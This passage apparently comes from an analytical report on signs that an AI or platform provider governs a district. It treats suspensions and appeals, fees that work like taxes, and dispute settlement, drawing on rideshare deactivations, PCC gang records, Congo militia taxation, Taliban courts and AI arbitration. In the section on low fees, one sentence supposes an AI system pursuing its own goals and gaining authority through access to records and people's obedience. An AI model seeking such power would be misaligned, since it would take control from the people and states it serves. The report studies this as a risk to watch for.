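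Evidence on how often removed drivers are reinstated appears contradictory. *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) cites Chicago city data showing that companies reinstated fewer than 4% of more than 30,000 drivers removed from rideshare platforms. In New York, the Independent Drivers Guild claims that its process won reinstatement for more than 4,000 drivers in a year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* quotes an Uber spokesperson who could not confirm the number and thought it might include old cases. The guild dismisses the legal defence fund's survey, which had 341 responses, as erroneous.

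Much of the gap could arise because the two figures count different groups. Chicago's figure covers everyone removed, including people who never appealed and people who should not be reinstated. The guild's figure covers only drivers whose cases it took up, which may be the strongest cases or those with simple faults such as late paperwork. Having an advocate may also help. ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026) describes several Uber drivers who got their accounts back after asking the television station for help. If people in the district regain their accounts mainly by knowing a journalist or an official, the formal appeal is largely ineffective.

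Restoring an account does not recover the income lost while it was closed. *FareShare* (2025) presents a tool for labour organisers to estimate the wages a driver loses during an appeal. Similarly, the farmer's account may reopen after the planting season has ended.

### Measuring sanctions

Seattle's rules are a model for what a provider could publish. In a guide, the Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2025) asks companies for counts of deactivations and reinstatements, and for statistics on how their challenge procedures perform. A weak state may be unable to demand these figures, so observers might have to estimate them from a household survey.

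Suppose the company has 40,000 users in the district and suspended 600 of them last year, once each. Each suspension closed all three services to the user, for 20 days on average. Of the 600 people, 180 had a working fallback for payments and 420 did not. The table is based on the assumption that suspensions were equally long in both groups.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions per 1,000 users | 600 ÷ 40,000 × 1,000 | 15 a year |
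| Share with a stated reason | 240 notices named the rule and the conduct | 40% |
| Share reversed on appeal | 30 of 120 appeals | 25% of appeals; 5% of all suspensions |
| Days without any payment service | 420 × 20 ÷ 600 | 14 per suspended person |

The last measure can also show how much harm comes from linking the accounts. Suppose 200 of the suspensions concerned land, and 140 of the people in those cases had no other way to pay or be paid. With separate accounts, they would have kept their payment service. The link therefore caused 140 × 20 = 2,800 of the 8,400 days that people spent unable to pay or be paid, or a third.

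The reversal rate is harder to interpret. If a quarter of appeals succeed, the reviewers may be fair or the original decisions may have been careless, while a low rate could reflect careful decisions or reviewers who uphold every suspension. An independent reviewer could help distinguish these explanations by examining a random 100 of the 600 suspensions, whether or not anyone appealed them. If 20 of the 100 were mistaken, the company probably made about 120 mistakes and corrected only 30.

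Anthropic's figures show how much these measures depend on what an AI company chooses to release. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans between January and June 2026. In the previous six months, it had banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. Reversals rose from 3.3% to 10.6% of appeals but remained well under 1% of bans.

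The rise might reflect more mistakes or a more generous review. Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason or publish a total number of users beside them, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate per 1,000 users. The numbers are large, but they do not suggest that Anthropic governs its users. Users can switch to rival products, and *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains that banned users can log in to export their data.

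WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* describes a courier whose appeal took several months, although Uber said that it resolves 99% of appeals within three days. The courier worked overtime on another app and still earned only 70% of his former income. Uber's figure can be accurate and still hide cases like his, so observers should report the longest waits as well as the average. They should also check whether the company ever suspends a chief or a district officer, because rules that are never enforced against powerful people may be a tool for managing everyone else.

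The number of sanctions can also mislead. If families leave disputed fields unplanted for fear of suspension, the company has no one to suspend. A falling rate of sanctions may mean that the company has relaxed its rules or that everyone now obeys them.

### Mild punishment and good records

The PCC, the São Paulo prison gang, relies heavily on suspensions and expulsions, which are very similar to closing an account, the only punishment available to an AI company. *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (Lessing and Denyer Willis, 2019) analysed internal PCC documents that police seized in 2012. Most covered about a year of the gang's drug business in the interior of São Paulo state, where it supplied drugs on credit to some 500 dealers. The files contained 203 individual punishments, of which one was an execution and the rest were suspensions and expulsions.

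The penalties for overdue debts followed a written schedule. A member's first suspension lasted 15 days. The second lasted 90 days, with 15 more days to pay, and the third meant expulsion. Dealers who were not full members got 20 days. In January 2012 the leadership announced that suspension would become automatic for anyone who missed the deadline, so the local disciplinarian no longer had to tell each debtor in person.

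The PCC kept a standard record for each person, with fields for earlier punishments and their dates. Local bookkeepers could not enter an expulsion until the central leadership had sent a summary of the case. More serious accusations went to trials with witnesses. An imprisoned PCC leader told Lessing that members elsewhere in Brazil could look up a person's past punishments. They seldom had to, because new arrivals were expected to disclose them, and lying about them was an offence.

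Lessing and Denyer Willis argue that the gang's records and fairness made its mild penalties effective. A suspended dealer lost some sales, and every future partner also learned that he was unreliable. If the gang had punished people arbitrarily, others would have learned little from a suspension and might have ignored it. Of 63 people expelled over debts, 27 had fled their home towns and could not be found.

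An AI provider could run such a system easily, since its records are complete, searchable and available everywhere at once. Fifteen-day suspensions with clear reasons and a fair appeal would be better for the farmer than arbitrary lifetime bans, but people might also obey them more readily, so mild sanctions are no reason for an observer to be less concerned.

An observer should look at what a record is about and who uses it, because good records alone do not indicate rule. A credit bureau keeps detailed files on people's defaults, and lenders act on them, but nobody takes orders from the bureau. If shopkeepers refuse credit to a man because he once planted a disputed field, they are helping to enforce the company's rule about farming. If he moves to another village and tells the shopkeeper about the suspension before she can look it up, he is helping to enforce the rule against himself,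 which is a stronger sign of authority.

The comparison has limits. These records mostly concern discipline among members and dealers, who had joined a criminal business, rather than the ordinary residents the PCC also governs. They come from one region, and some violent punishments may have gone unrecorded, though Lessing and Denyer Willis doubt there were many. Above all, dealers knew they might go to prison, where the PCC could protect or hurt them. Scholars disagree about whether PCC members obey because of shared norms or fear, and these records cannot settle the question.

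### Fraud, safety and the state's own law

Fraud control is the most common innocent explanation for a suspension. A person who uses a false identity for payments may well use it for land claims too, so temporarily closing linked accounts can also make sense. The condition for restoring an account helps show why the company suspended it. If a farmer has to prove his identity, the company was probably protecting its system, but if he has to plough up his crop, it was enforcing obedience.

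Safety rules raise a harder problem, because a careful hearing takes time and a dangerous person may do harm before it ends. Uber makes this argument against a New York City law on wrongful deactivations. It says the law would shield drivers who behave dangerously and force it to keep drivers it does not want, according to The News International's *Uber sues NYC, claiming new 'driver protection law' risks rider safety* (2026). A district court blocked the law, and unions have asked an appeals court to lift the block, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*. An appeals panel upheld Seattle's ordinance, however, against a free-speech challenge, according to Law360's *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*.

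Uber's argument justifies acting quickly, but not refusing a review afterwards. A provider worried about safety can suspend someone at once, hold a hearing within days and limit the suspension to the service in which the danger arose. A man who threatens a nurse may have to stay away from the clinic, but he can still receive his wages. If a provider insists on suspending someone from every service and rejects any later review, safety is a less convincing explanation.

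The company may also be enforcing the state's own law. If a land act requires registration within thirty days, the company is acting on the ministry's behalf. An observer can check the act and find out whether the ministry can change the rule or lift a suspension without the company's consent. A company also supports the state when it passes evidence of an offense to the police and accepts the court's verdict, even if it closes the offender's account too. Twitch tells people to report serious crimes to the authorities first and says that its own process is no substitute for them.

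A company can govern users even when its rules match the law. The PCC, a Brazilian criminal organisation, bans theft and rape, as the state does, and still governs. In a weak state, a company that enforces the law may be the only body that does, and it can choose which laws to enforce and against whom. Observers should also check whether the company's rule came before the law. If the company enforced a rule for a year before a ministry adopted it in the same words, the company made the rule, though the ministry may have adopted it because it was sensible.

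## Fees that work like taxes

A trader who pays the company two cents to send money to her supplier is buying a service. If the company takes a share of everything she sells, and she can't sell without paying it, the charge works more like a tax. Many charges fall between these cases, so an outside observer has to judge how close each one is to a tax.

### Telling a price from a tax

People pay a price for something they chose and could have gone without, whereas an authority compels them to pay a tax and gives them nothing in particular in return. Five questions help tell the two apart.

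1. Can people avoid the charge without a serious loss?
2. Does it pay for a service they chose?
3. Does it rise with their income or turnover instead of the cost of serving them?
4. Do people who do not use the service bear it too?
5. Do officials collect it, or make people pay it?

It matters most whether people can avoid the fee and whether they chose the service, because these two things define a tax-like fee, the third of the six signs. The fee for registering a land sale is tax-like, even though it resembles an ordinary price, because the company itself requires families to register within thirty days. *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* describes a similar case from Medellín, where Lessing found a gang that would settle a domestic dispute if called and then charge both partners, though at most one of them had chosen the service.

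A charge that rises with turnover is weaker evidence. Recording the sale of a large plot costs the company about as much as recording the sale of a small one, so a fee of 2% of the sale price has little to do with cost. But estate agents also charge percentages, and a payment company may lose more when a large payment is fraudulent.

Officials can turn a company's fee into a tax by making people pay it. If the district officer refuses market licences to traders who do not accept payments through the company, traders have to pay its fee to stay in business. If the company only collects a market tax and passes the money to the ministry, the tax belongs to the state. The observer should find out who sets the rate and who keeps the proceeds, because a tax collector can become a ruler, as the East India Company did after it gained the right to collect revenue.

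Fees can also take the form of goods, labour or information. *The Legacy of Rebel Taxation on Post-Conflict Fiscal Capacity* (Arroyo Petro, Bove and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset that counts food and supplies as taxes if rebels collect them routinely, but not if individual soldiers occasionally demand them. By the same standard, the company would be collecting a labour tax if it closed the account of anyone who did not spend fifteen minutes a week correcting its translations. With 40,000 users, that comes to 10,000 hours a week, the work of 250 full-time employees.

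Information is harder to judge as a fee, because every service needs some. A land register must record where a field ends, but not who visits the family that owns it. Information that the service does not need works like a fee if people cannot refuse to give it. Its value in money is usually guesswork, so the observer should list what the company collects without estimating what it is worth.

### The bandit who stays

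*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) explains why someone strong enough to rob people might prefer to tax them. The argument begins with "roving bandits", who plunder a place and move on. People who expect to lose whatever they produce have little reason to produce it, so the bandits find little to steal.

Now suppose one bandit drives off the others and settles. He can take from next year's harvest as well as this one, so he gains if people plant more. He takes a regular share, leaves the rest, and protects his taxpayers from other thieves. He also pays for roads or other public goods whenever his share of the extra income exceeds the cost. Olson calls him a "stationary bandit". He got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects but also fought the roving bandits. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the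 roving bandits.

A simple example can show the limit of the stationary bandit's restraint. Suppose people would produce 100 if nobody taxed them, and a tax rate of t reduces this to 100(1 − t). The bandit collects t times that amount, or 100t(1 − t).

| Tax rate | What people produce | What the bandit collects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 |
| 30% | 70 | 21 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 |
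| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The derivative of revenue with respect to the rate t is 100(1 − 2t), so revenue peaks at a rate of 50%. Above that, people cut back so much that a higher rate brings in less. Olson argues that a purely selfish ruler will choose the rate that brings in the most, so his subjects are better off than under roving bandits but still pay as much as he can get.

A bandit who is about to leave has no reason to stop at 50%. People who expected that rate have already grown 50, so he can seize all of it. That is twice a year's tax, but they will plant little the next year. A bandit who stays and collects 25 a year has taken more than 50 by the third year.

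If he expects to stay for long, he may even charge less than 50%. At 40% he collects 24 in the first year, one less than the maximum. But suppose that at 40% people invest some of what they keep and production grows by 5% a year, while at 50% it does not grow. He then collects 25.2 in the second year and about 26.5 in the third, for a three-year total of about 75.7, compared with 75 at the 50% rate.

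Spending on order works the same way. If a bandit who stays spends 5 on guards, and this raises what people would produce without taxes from 100 to 140, a 50% tax that halves production brings in 35. After paying the guards he has 30, compared with 25 before. But if the benefit takes a year to arrive, a bandit who is leaving this year will not hire guards.

How much a ruler will spend on the public depends on the share of people's income he takes. If he takes half, he gains from spending another dollar only if it raises their total income by more than two dollars. A company that takes 3% would need a gain of more than about $33 for each dollar it spent, so a small fee gives it little reason to provide public order.

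An ordinary monopolist faces a similar curve, so a high charge alone doesn't distinguish a ruler from a greedy supplier. The breadth of the charge is more informative. A company that sells only cooking gas profits when people buy more gas, but one that takes a share of every sale profits when anyone in the district earns more. That second company might therefore pay for street lights or guards at the market, though such spending can also be charity or advertising.

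### What armed groups tax in eastern Congo

*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) tested part of this reasoning in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The central government had lost direct control of large areas there, and militias, foreign-backed groups and units of the national army all levied illegal taxes.

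No statistics on these taxes existed, so ten surveyors reconstructed them. They spent a week in each of 239 villages, where they worked with elders and people in the mining trade and interviewed six to eight randomly chosen households. For each year from 1995 to 2013, they recorded who controlled the village and its mines, what those in control taxed, and whether they provided security. The study covers 411 mining sites.

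The test depends on coltan being easier to tax than gold. Porters carry coltan, a metal ore used in electronics, in bags of up to 75 kilograms, and an armed group can stop them on the road and tax each load. A gold miner finds at most about ten grams in a day and can easily hide it. In 2000, demand linked to Sony's PlayStation 2 pushed the price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram, but the price collapsed at the end of the year. Gold rose after 2006, and by 2012 it cost up to six times as much.

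Sánchez de la Sierra compared places with and without each mineral as its price changed. He used American prices because armed groups could affect local prices and villagers did not reliably remember them.

When the price of coltan rose, armed groups took control of the mines, set up customs posts and protected the miners. Doubling the price raised an index of these activities by 0.16 standard deviations, or about a sixth of the typical variation between places. The effect was concentrated near airstrips, where traders flew the coltan out.

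When gold became more valuable, the groups settled instead in the villages where miners' families lived and spent the money, which were on average ten hours' walk from the mines. A doubling of the gold price raised an index of control and protection in these villages by 0.33 standard deviations. Since the groups could not tax the gold itself, they sold permits to work at the mines and taxed the village food markets. They were also more likely to set up a tax administration.

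Armed groups taxed what they could see. One militia, the NDC-R, ran a census and tax audits and issued tax tokens to collect a monthly charge from 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It also took 10% of businesses' turnover, a rate it set to compete with the state's. An AI company that processes payments already has a record of every sale. Cash, like gold, is easy to conceal, so a district that gives up cash makes its income far easier to tax.

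The taxes did not always leave people poorer. An index of household welfare, based on cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village, was 0.24 standard deviations higher than the study would otherwise predict under militias, and 0.32 higher under army units. Villages under foreign-backed groups saw no such gain. These estimates are less secure than those for taxation, because armed groups may choose villages that are about to prosper. However, a comparison based on a 2003 peace agreement also favoured the militias. The study relies on people's memories, which the surveyors could check against one another but not against official records.

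*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) uses the same data as Sánchez de la Sierra to test whether groups behave better when they expect to stay, which he did not test. It examines the FDLR, an armed group of Rwandan origin that had weak ties to the Congolese population and controlled 18 of the villages. In 2007 and 2008, the FDLR took about $500 a year from each village through a regular charge on households and about $83 through pillage.

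In 2009, about 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers stopped the FDLR from taxing these villages. But the army could not fully protect the villages, and the FDLR regrouped in a nearby forest. Its pillaging of the villages rose by 350% but did not change elsewhere. A former member of an armed group told the researchers, "Those who prefer to pillage, it is because they know they cannot stay."

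All 18 villages were in one chiefdom, so something else about the area could have mattered, although the researchers found no evidence that revenge or ordinary fighting explained the change. A later version of the study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, adds that negotiating with rebels avoided the plunder but damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

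A company can raise its fees and sell its records before its contract ends, so an observer should check the end date. A sudden fee increase in the last year may mean that the company is making what money it can before it leaves, whereas an increase just after a twenty-year renewal is more consistent with growing authority.

### What rebel taxes leave behind

A tax system can outlast the group that built it. Rebels who regularly tax people keep lists of households, train collectors and get people used to paying. A later government may be able to use all of this, but it may also find that people regard the rebels as the rightful collectors, or that it can't dismantle their system.

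Arroyo Petro and colleagues compared tax revenue before and after the end of conflicts in 16 countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 2000 and 2015. Where rebels had taxed civilians, later state revenue was higher by an average of 1.36 percentage points of national income. That is large relative to the sample's average revenue of about 12%, but the estimate is imprecise and only weakly statistically significant.

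The gap was wider where fighting ended without a military victory, reaching about six points in the fourth year, though this result comes from only eight countries. Negotiated endings may let a government take over the rebels' records and staff. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational. They also cite a study with a contrary finding from Côte d'Ivoire, where people who had lived under rebel rule were more willing to condone tax evasion seven years after the country reunited.

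In the district, the ministry could likewise inherit a good list of businesses and a population used to paying electronically. It would need a legal right to the records, and staff who could use them. Without these, the company's fee might make people less willing to pay the state as well.

### App-store commissions

Apple's commission on iPhone apps is a useful test case because courts have examined it closely. The headline rate is 30% of what customers pay in an app. The fee depends on the price of the sale rather than the cost of processing it, and developers who want to reach iPhone users have had few ways to avoid it. But developers choose to sell through the store and receive a real service there.

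A charge that Apple introduced in the United States in January 2024 was closer to a tax. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) says Apple began letting apps link to outside websites, where customers could pay by other means, but charged the developer 27% of anything a customer bought within seven days of following the link. Developers who used another payment service still owed Apple nearly the full commission.

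In April 2025 a federal judge found that Apple had wilfully defied an earlier order to let apps link to outside payment options, and barred it from charging any commission on purchases made through those links. An appeals court upheld the finding that December but ruled that a permanent ban on commission went too far. It said Apple could recover costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to support the links once the lower court had approved a rate.

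In August 2026 Apple proposed commission rates of 5% to 15% on linked purchases, while Epic Games, the developer that brought the case, argues for zero. As of mid-November no rate had been set and the commission was 0%. The Supreme Court agreed in June to hear Apple's appeal (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*) and will hear arguments on 11 January 2027. It will decide only whether a judge can punish a company for breaking the spirit of an order that did not mention commissions, not whether the 27% commission was fair.

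In October 2025 Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled in favour of about 36 million Apple users who said that the company's 30% commission was excessive and unfair. According to the news site Verdict, the tribunal found a persistent and significant gap between Apple's charges and its costs, and compared the commission with those of rival stores such as Steam. Apple had argued that the tribunal should consider the benefits of its whole "ecosystem" of devices, software and services, but this argument largely failed, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. The following month, in *Dr. Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025), the tribunal found that none of Apple's grounds of appeal had a real prospect of success.

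Google faces similar claims over Android apps. Law360's *Google Wins Approval For £260M Deal To End App-Fee Claim* describes a settlement with British developers that the tribunal approved in September 2026. A separate trial over a claim for more than £1 billion opened the next month, according to Law360's *Google Accused Of Restricting App Market At £1B Trial*.

These commissions resemble taxes in some respects, but they are poor evidence that Apple or Google governs anyone, because courts can decide what both companies may charge and officials do not collect the money for the companies. The British tribunal needed a 28-day trial to do its work, and a magistrate who visits the district a few times a year would struggle to do the same.

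### A service that begins free

Suppose the company in the district processes payments for free for two years. Traders stop handling cash, and the last money agent closes. The company then charges sellers 3% of every sale. People chose the service when it cost nothing, but now they have no practical way to refuse the fee.

A charge on every sale also reaches people who never use the system. Suppose a farmer sells a sack of maize to a trader for $40, the trader sells it to a miller for $60, the miller sells it to a shop for $80 and the shop sells it to a family for $100. The company takes 3% of each sale, a total of $8.40. If the family pays the shop in cash, the company still collects $5.40 on the earlier sales, and the family pays some or all of that through a higher price.

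The fee can be heavy for traders because it doesn't depend on their profits. A trader who buys goods for $95 and sells them for $100 makes $5 before the fee, and the company takes $3 of that.

Free introductory periods are common and often innocent. A payment system is of little use until many people have joined, and investors may cover its losses until then. The observer should find out what the company told people at the start. If it published the 3% charge before anyone gave up cash, traders could take it into account. The charge is more suspicious if the company announced it only after the money agents had gone.

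### Measuring the charge

The observer should compare the fee with an estimate of the company's cost. If the average payment is $10, the company collects 30 cents. Carrying one more payment might cost it 2 cents, or 10 cents with a fair share of the cost of building and running the system included. The fee is then 15 times the lower estimate and three times the higher one. The observer should report both ratios, because the result depends heavily on how the company spreads the cost of developing its AI.

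Outsiders rarely see a company's accounts, but they can compare its prices in different places, as the British tribunal compared app stores. If the company charges 3% in the district but 1% in the provincial capital, where it has three rivals, the difference needs an explanation. Poor roads and unreliable electricity may account for some of it.

The share of household spending that goes to the fee shows how much it matters to the people who bear it. A family may see no charge on its phone, because sellers pay the fee. But if sellers pass on the full amount, a family that buys $1,000 of goods carrying the same fees as the maize bears $84, or 8.4%. To measure this share, an observer has to follow a few common goods from farm to shop and ask what the seller paid in fees at each stage.

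How people respond to a fee increase helps show whether they can avoid the fee. Suppose the company raises the fee from 1% to 3%, and monthly payments fall from $1,000,000 to $960,000. Its revenue rises from $10,000 to $28,800, and almost nobody has left. Those who stayed may have no alternative, or they may still think the service is worth the money. Interviews can help separate these explanations, especially if the observer asks where else people tried to go.

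These figures also give a rough idea of how much more the company could take. Payments fell by $20,000 for each percentage point added to the fee. If that continued, revenue would keep rising until the fee reached about 25%. This estimate is unreliable because it extends a straight line from two low rates to a much higher one, but a company charging 3% still seems to be collecting far less than it could. It may be keeping the fee low because it wants trade to grow, like Olson's settled bandit, because it fears the ministry, or because it doesn't want to exploit people.

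Finally, the observer should check how the company spends the revenue. Servers and repairs are normal costs of a payment system, and dividends suggest a profitable monopoly. If the money pays for patrols that check whether families have left disputed fields unplanted, the company is taxing people to enforce its own rules.

### When the provider charges little or nothing

A low fee is only mildly reassuring. A company funded by investors or a government contract, like a gang with drug income, may not need to tax the people it governs. Outside income can also reduce a group's interest in governing, which is some reassurance. In the Congo study, armed groups that could tax valuable coltan at the mines dismantled their tax offices and courts in the nearby villages. But outside income does not always have this effect, and a provider's reasons for governing may have little to do with money.

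The company might also fund itself with a donor's grant or by selling what it learns from the payment records. An AI system pursuing its own goals might have little use for fees if someone else already paid for its computers. It could gain more from access to records and from people's habit of following its instructions.

Free services can also leave people with less influence. A company that depends on fees loses income when traders leave, so it has some reason to listen to them. If a donor pays the whole bill, the company may lose no money when traders leave.

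The company can also use low fees to reward obedience, and an average can hide this. It might normally charge 3% but charge nothing to families that follow its planting rule. As more families obey, the average fee falls, so the observer should record who pays as well as how much.

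## Use of the provider to settle disputes

A dispute usually has a loser, who must accept a decision he did not want, whereas people may pay a small fee or follow a sensible rule without minding much. If two families in the district claim the same field and the company's system awards it to one of them, the other could go on planting. If that family stops, though no state court has ordered it to, the company has obtained the kind of obedience that Weber used to define authority.

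### From information to judgment

Many services help people with disputes without deciding them. A proposed scale has five levels, and the parties are less free to ignore the provider at each successive level.

| Rung | Example from a quarrel over a field | What the parties can do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal information | The system explains how the land act treats unregistered plots | Ignore it |
| Advice | The system tells one family that its claim is weak and suggests an offer | Ignore it |
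| Mediation | The system carries offers between the families until they agree | Refuse to settle |
| Agreed decision | Both families promise beforehand to accept the system's ruling | Refuse at the start, but not after losing |
| Imposed decision | The system rules at one family's request, though the other never agreed to take part | Obey or bear the penalty |

Using the provider to settle disputes becomes a warning sign when the parties agree to be bound by its decision, because one of them may then have to accept an outcome against its wishes. The sign is weak if the parties had a real choice and a state court will enforce the decision. In ordinary commercial arbitration, for example, two firms agree to let a private arbitrator decide their dispute, but the arbitrator relies on the state's authority: if the loser will not pay, the winner asks a court to compel payment. The sign is strong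 when the provider can impose a decision without the state's help.

Research on rebel courts supports excluding mediation from the warning signs. Grasse, Sexton and Wright (2024) argue in *Courting Civilians During Conflict* that mediation works when the parties can find a settlement both prefer to keep. A court can enforce its rulings by coercion, so it can also settle disputes in which the loser would gain by breaking the settlement.

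A provider's formal role in settling disputes can understate its authority. If people must promise to accept the provider's rulings before they can open a payment account, those rulings are imposed on them, even though they formally agreed. If the provider also keeps the land register, its advice can amount to a decision, because a family told that its claim is weak has probably learned how the provider will record the plot.

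### The Taliban's courts

After losing power in Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban rebuilt a court system while fighting the new government. Jackson's 2018 study for the think tank ODI, based on interviews about 20 districts, dates the first judges to around 2006. By 2011 the Taliban had district courts, provincial courts and a supreme court in Pakistan that heard appeals.

Where there was no permanent court, a person with a complaint wrote to the Taliban's district governor, who summoned the other side by letter. The governor settled small matters himself. In larger ones, a judge tried mediation first. If that failed, he heard witnesses, read each side's written account and ruled. People told Jackson that a judge could arrive by motorbike within hours and finish by evening, so a dispute could go from mediation to an imposed ruling in a day.

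Some people who took disputes to the Taliban did not support it. A former member of the Taliban leadership told Jackson that people came from government-held areas because they wanted justice, not because they wanted the Taliban. He had reason to boast, but Grasse and colleagues cite similar testimony from an American official who did not. John Sopko, who oversaw American reconstruction spending in Afghanistan, told Congress in 2020 that three Afghans he worked with had advised their families to take disputes to the Taliban instead of the government.

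Afghan state courts were slow, expensive to reach and often corrupt. Gulf News' *Taliban justice gains favour as official Afghan courts fail* describes a state judge in Spin Boldak, a populous district on the Pakistani border, who did not speak the main local language and usually heard two or three cases a month. According to *Living with the Taleban (3)*, the Taliban's court in Dasht-e Archi, a northern district, heard many cases every week, most of them about land. The two accounts cover different places and years, so they show only roughly how demand differed. The National's *Afghans flock to Taliban courts seeking swift justice* cites research in 12 of the country's 34 provinces that found more than 63% of government prosecutors had only a high-school diploma.

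The Taliban could also enforce their rulings. In Ghaziabad district, two families quarrelled over a forest and went to arbitration. The losing family broke the ruling and nobody punished it. Taliban judges then heard the case and threatened either family with arson if it disobeyed. The quarrel ended, and even villagers with little sympathy for the Taliban approved.

Losers had reasons besides fear to obey. One man who lost a case said he was not upset with the judges because they had followed Islamic law, which he could not oppose. But Jackson found in interviews that losers often thought the judgments arbitrary or extreme, and that few people appealed, because they feared the consequences of challenging the Taliban.

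Even a person who brought a case could lose control of it. In Helmand province, a teenager accidentally broke another boy's arm, and the injured boy's parents asked the Taliban to make the teenager pay the medical bills. The judge jailed him instead. Fearing a feud, the parents begged for his release and paid the fine themselves. A mediator could not have imposed this outcome, because the parents could have withdrawn.

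Grasse and colleagues measured how public opinion changed when a Taliban court arrived in a district. They used field reports on where the courts operated between 2011 and 2013, and a quarterly NATO-commissioned survey that asked Afghans whether they would take a dispute to a government court. The Taliban did not choose districts at random, so simply comparing districts with and without Taliban courts would be misleading. The researchers therefore weighted the districts that never had a court so that their average matched that of the court districts in the years before the courts arrived. They used any later gap between the two groups to estimate the courts' effect.

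| Survey answer | Average | Change after a Taliban court arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a dispute to a government court | 46% | Down 7 points |
| Says the government has more influence locally than its opponents | 71% | Down 7 points |
| Thinks the Taliban's return would be good for the country | 21% | Up 5 points |

As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the courts had arrived in 2010 or 2011, before most of them did. Only two of thirty tests showed a significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. However, the survey question was hypothetical, and some people may have been afraid to praise the government's courts. The researchers doubt that this fear explains the whole change.

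Violent disputes between civilians, especially over land, became less common where the Taliban held courts. Reports of ordinary crime did not fall, which suggests that people had not merely stopped reporting. Taliban intimidation of civilians increased. The researchers think that the courts also gave people a reason to want the Taliban to stay, since a family that had won a field in court might lose it if the government came back. Jackson found that people often reopened cases in places where control changed hands.

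Jackson and Weigand (2020), in *Rebel rule of law*, conclude from dozens of interviews that the Taliban used their courts to replace customary ways of settling disputes as well as state courts. When the Taliban took the whole country in 2021, they removed the former government's judges and prosecutors, according to The Diplomat's *Providing Rural Justice Aided Taliban's Takeover of Afghanistan* (2024). A military victory made that possible, and it is hard to say how much the earlier courts contributed.

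Grasse and colleagues quote Jackson's argument that Taliban governance came before the capture of territory and prepared the way for it. A provider may likewise begin settling disputes early, while the state still seems to outside observers to be in charge.

The company in the district has no fighters and cannot threaten arson, but it already holds the land records. According to the ODI study, Taliban fighters who seized a town took its land deeds and marriage records, and the movement bribed or coerced officials to obtain others, partly so that its judges would know who owned what. The company can look up a field's owner in its own database and, if it rules against that owner, change the entry.

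### Online marketplaces

The number of disputes a provider handles does not measure its authority. *(A)I rest my case* (Duncan, Leroni and Mahomed, 2026) reports that eBay's resolution centre handled about 60 million disputes a year at its peak, more than the civil courts of the United States. Most of these cases fall between mediation and agreed decision, because the buyer and seller first try to settle, and if they fail, eBay decides under terms that both accepted when they joined.

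eBay's role in settling disputes is weak evidence of governing authority because the disputes are about purchases made on eBay. A shop that runs a refund desk is in much the same position. The evidence would be stronger if neighbours asked eBay to decide where a fence should go and then moved the fence to comply with its decision.

Some online systems help the parties negotiate but don't decide the dispute. Duncan and colleagues describe automated negotiation, in which each side privately enters its limit, and software checks whether the limits allow a deal. If the buyer of a broken pump would accept $60 and the seller would pay up to $80, the software can propose $70 without revealing either limit. If the buyer wants at least $90, there is no deal and the dispute continues. This is a form of mediation, since neither side has to accept a result it dislikes.

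The procedure for disputes over internet domain names is closer to adjudication. Since 1999 it has decided, entirely online and typically within 60 days, whether a person may keep a name that a trademark owner claims. Its authority rests on the consent people give when they register a name, although anyone who wants a common kind of web address has little choice about the terms. A registrant who loses can still go to court. The procedure covers only one narrow kind of property, so it provides limited evidence about rule over a population.

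### AI legal help and AI arbitration

Most recent AI services for disputes only give information or advice. *Workplace Disputes Make Up 37% of Queries* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on My AI Lawyer, a South African chatbot. It can only inform or advise a worker about an unfair dismissal, because the employer is not part of the conversation and does not have to act on it. *A Bridge or Substitute for Justice*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes BarefootLaw, an NGO in Uganda run by Gerald Abila that tries to bring legal help to remote populations. Legal information and advice can even reduce a dominant provider's authority, if local people learn from it that they may take the provider to court.

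Use in arbitration is a stronger warning sign. On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large private provider of arbitrators, began offering an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. According to the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, both parties must opt in. They submit their claims and evidence and check that the system has summarised them correctly. The system then drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it, changes it if necessary and issues it.

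The result is an agreed decision and formally a human one, but the parties do not see the system's draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or merely signed it. An observer would want the association to publish how often its arbitrators change the draft's outcome.

So far there has been little to observe. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the AI arbitration system had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. It also describes a companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, which gives a non-binding prediction of the outcome based on one party's submission.

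In January 2025, a startup announced Arbitrus.ai, an AI-powered arbitration service. Its founders promised more consistent results than human arbitrators give, according to LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service Promising Reduced Costs* (2025). They designed it to work under the Federal Arbitration Act, the US law under which courts enforce arbitration agreements and awards. The parties would agree to be bound by its decisions, but courts might not enforce them. *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026) concludes that under the current act, courts cannot enforce an award that an AI system made without a human.

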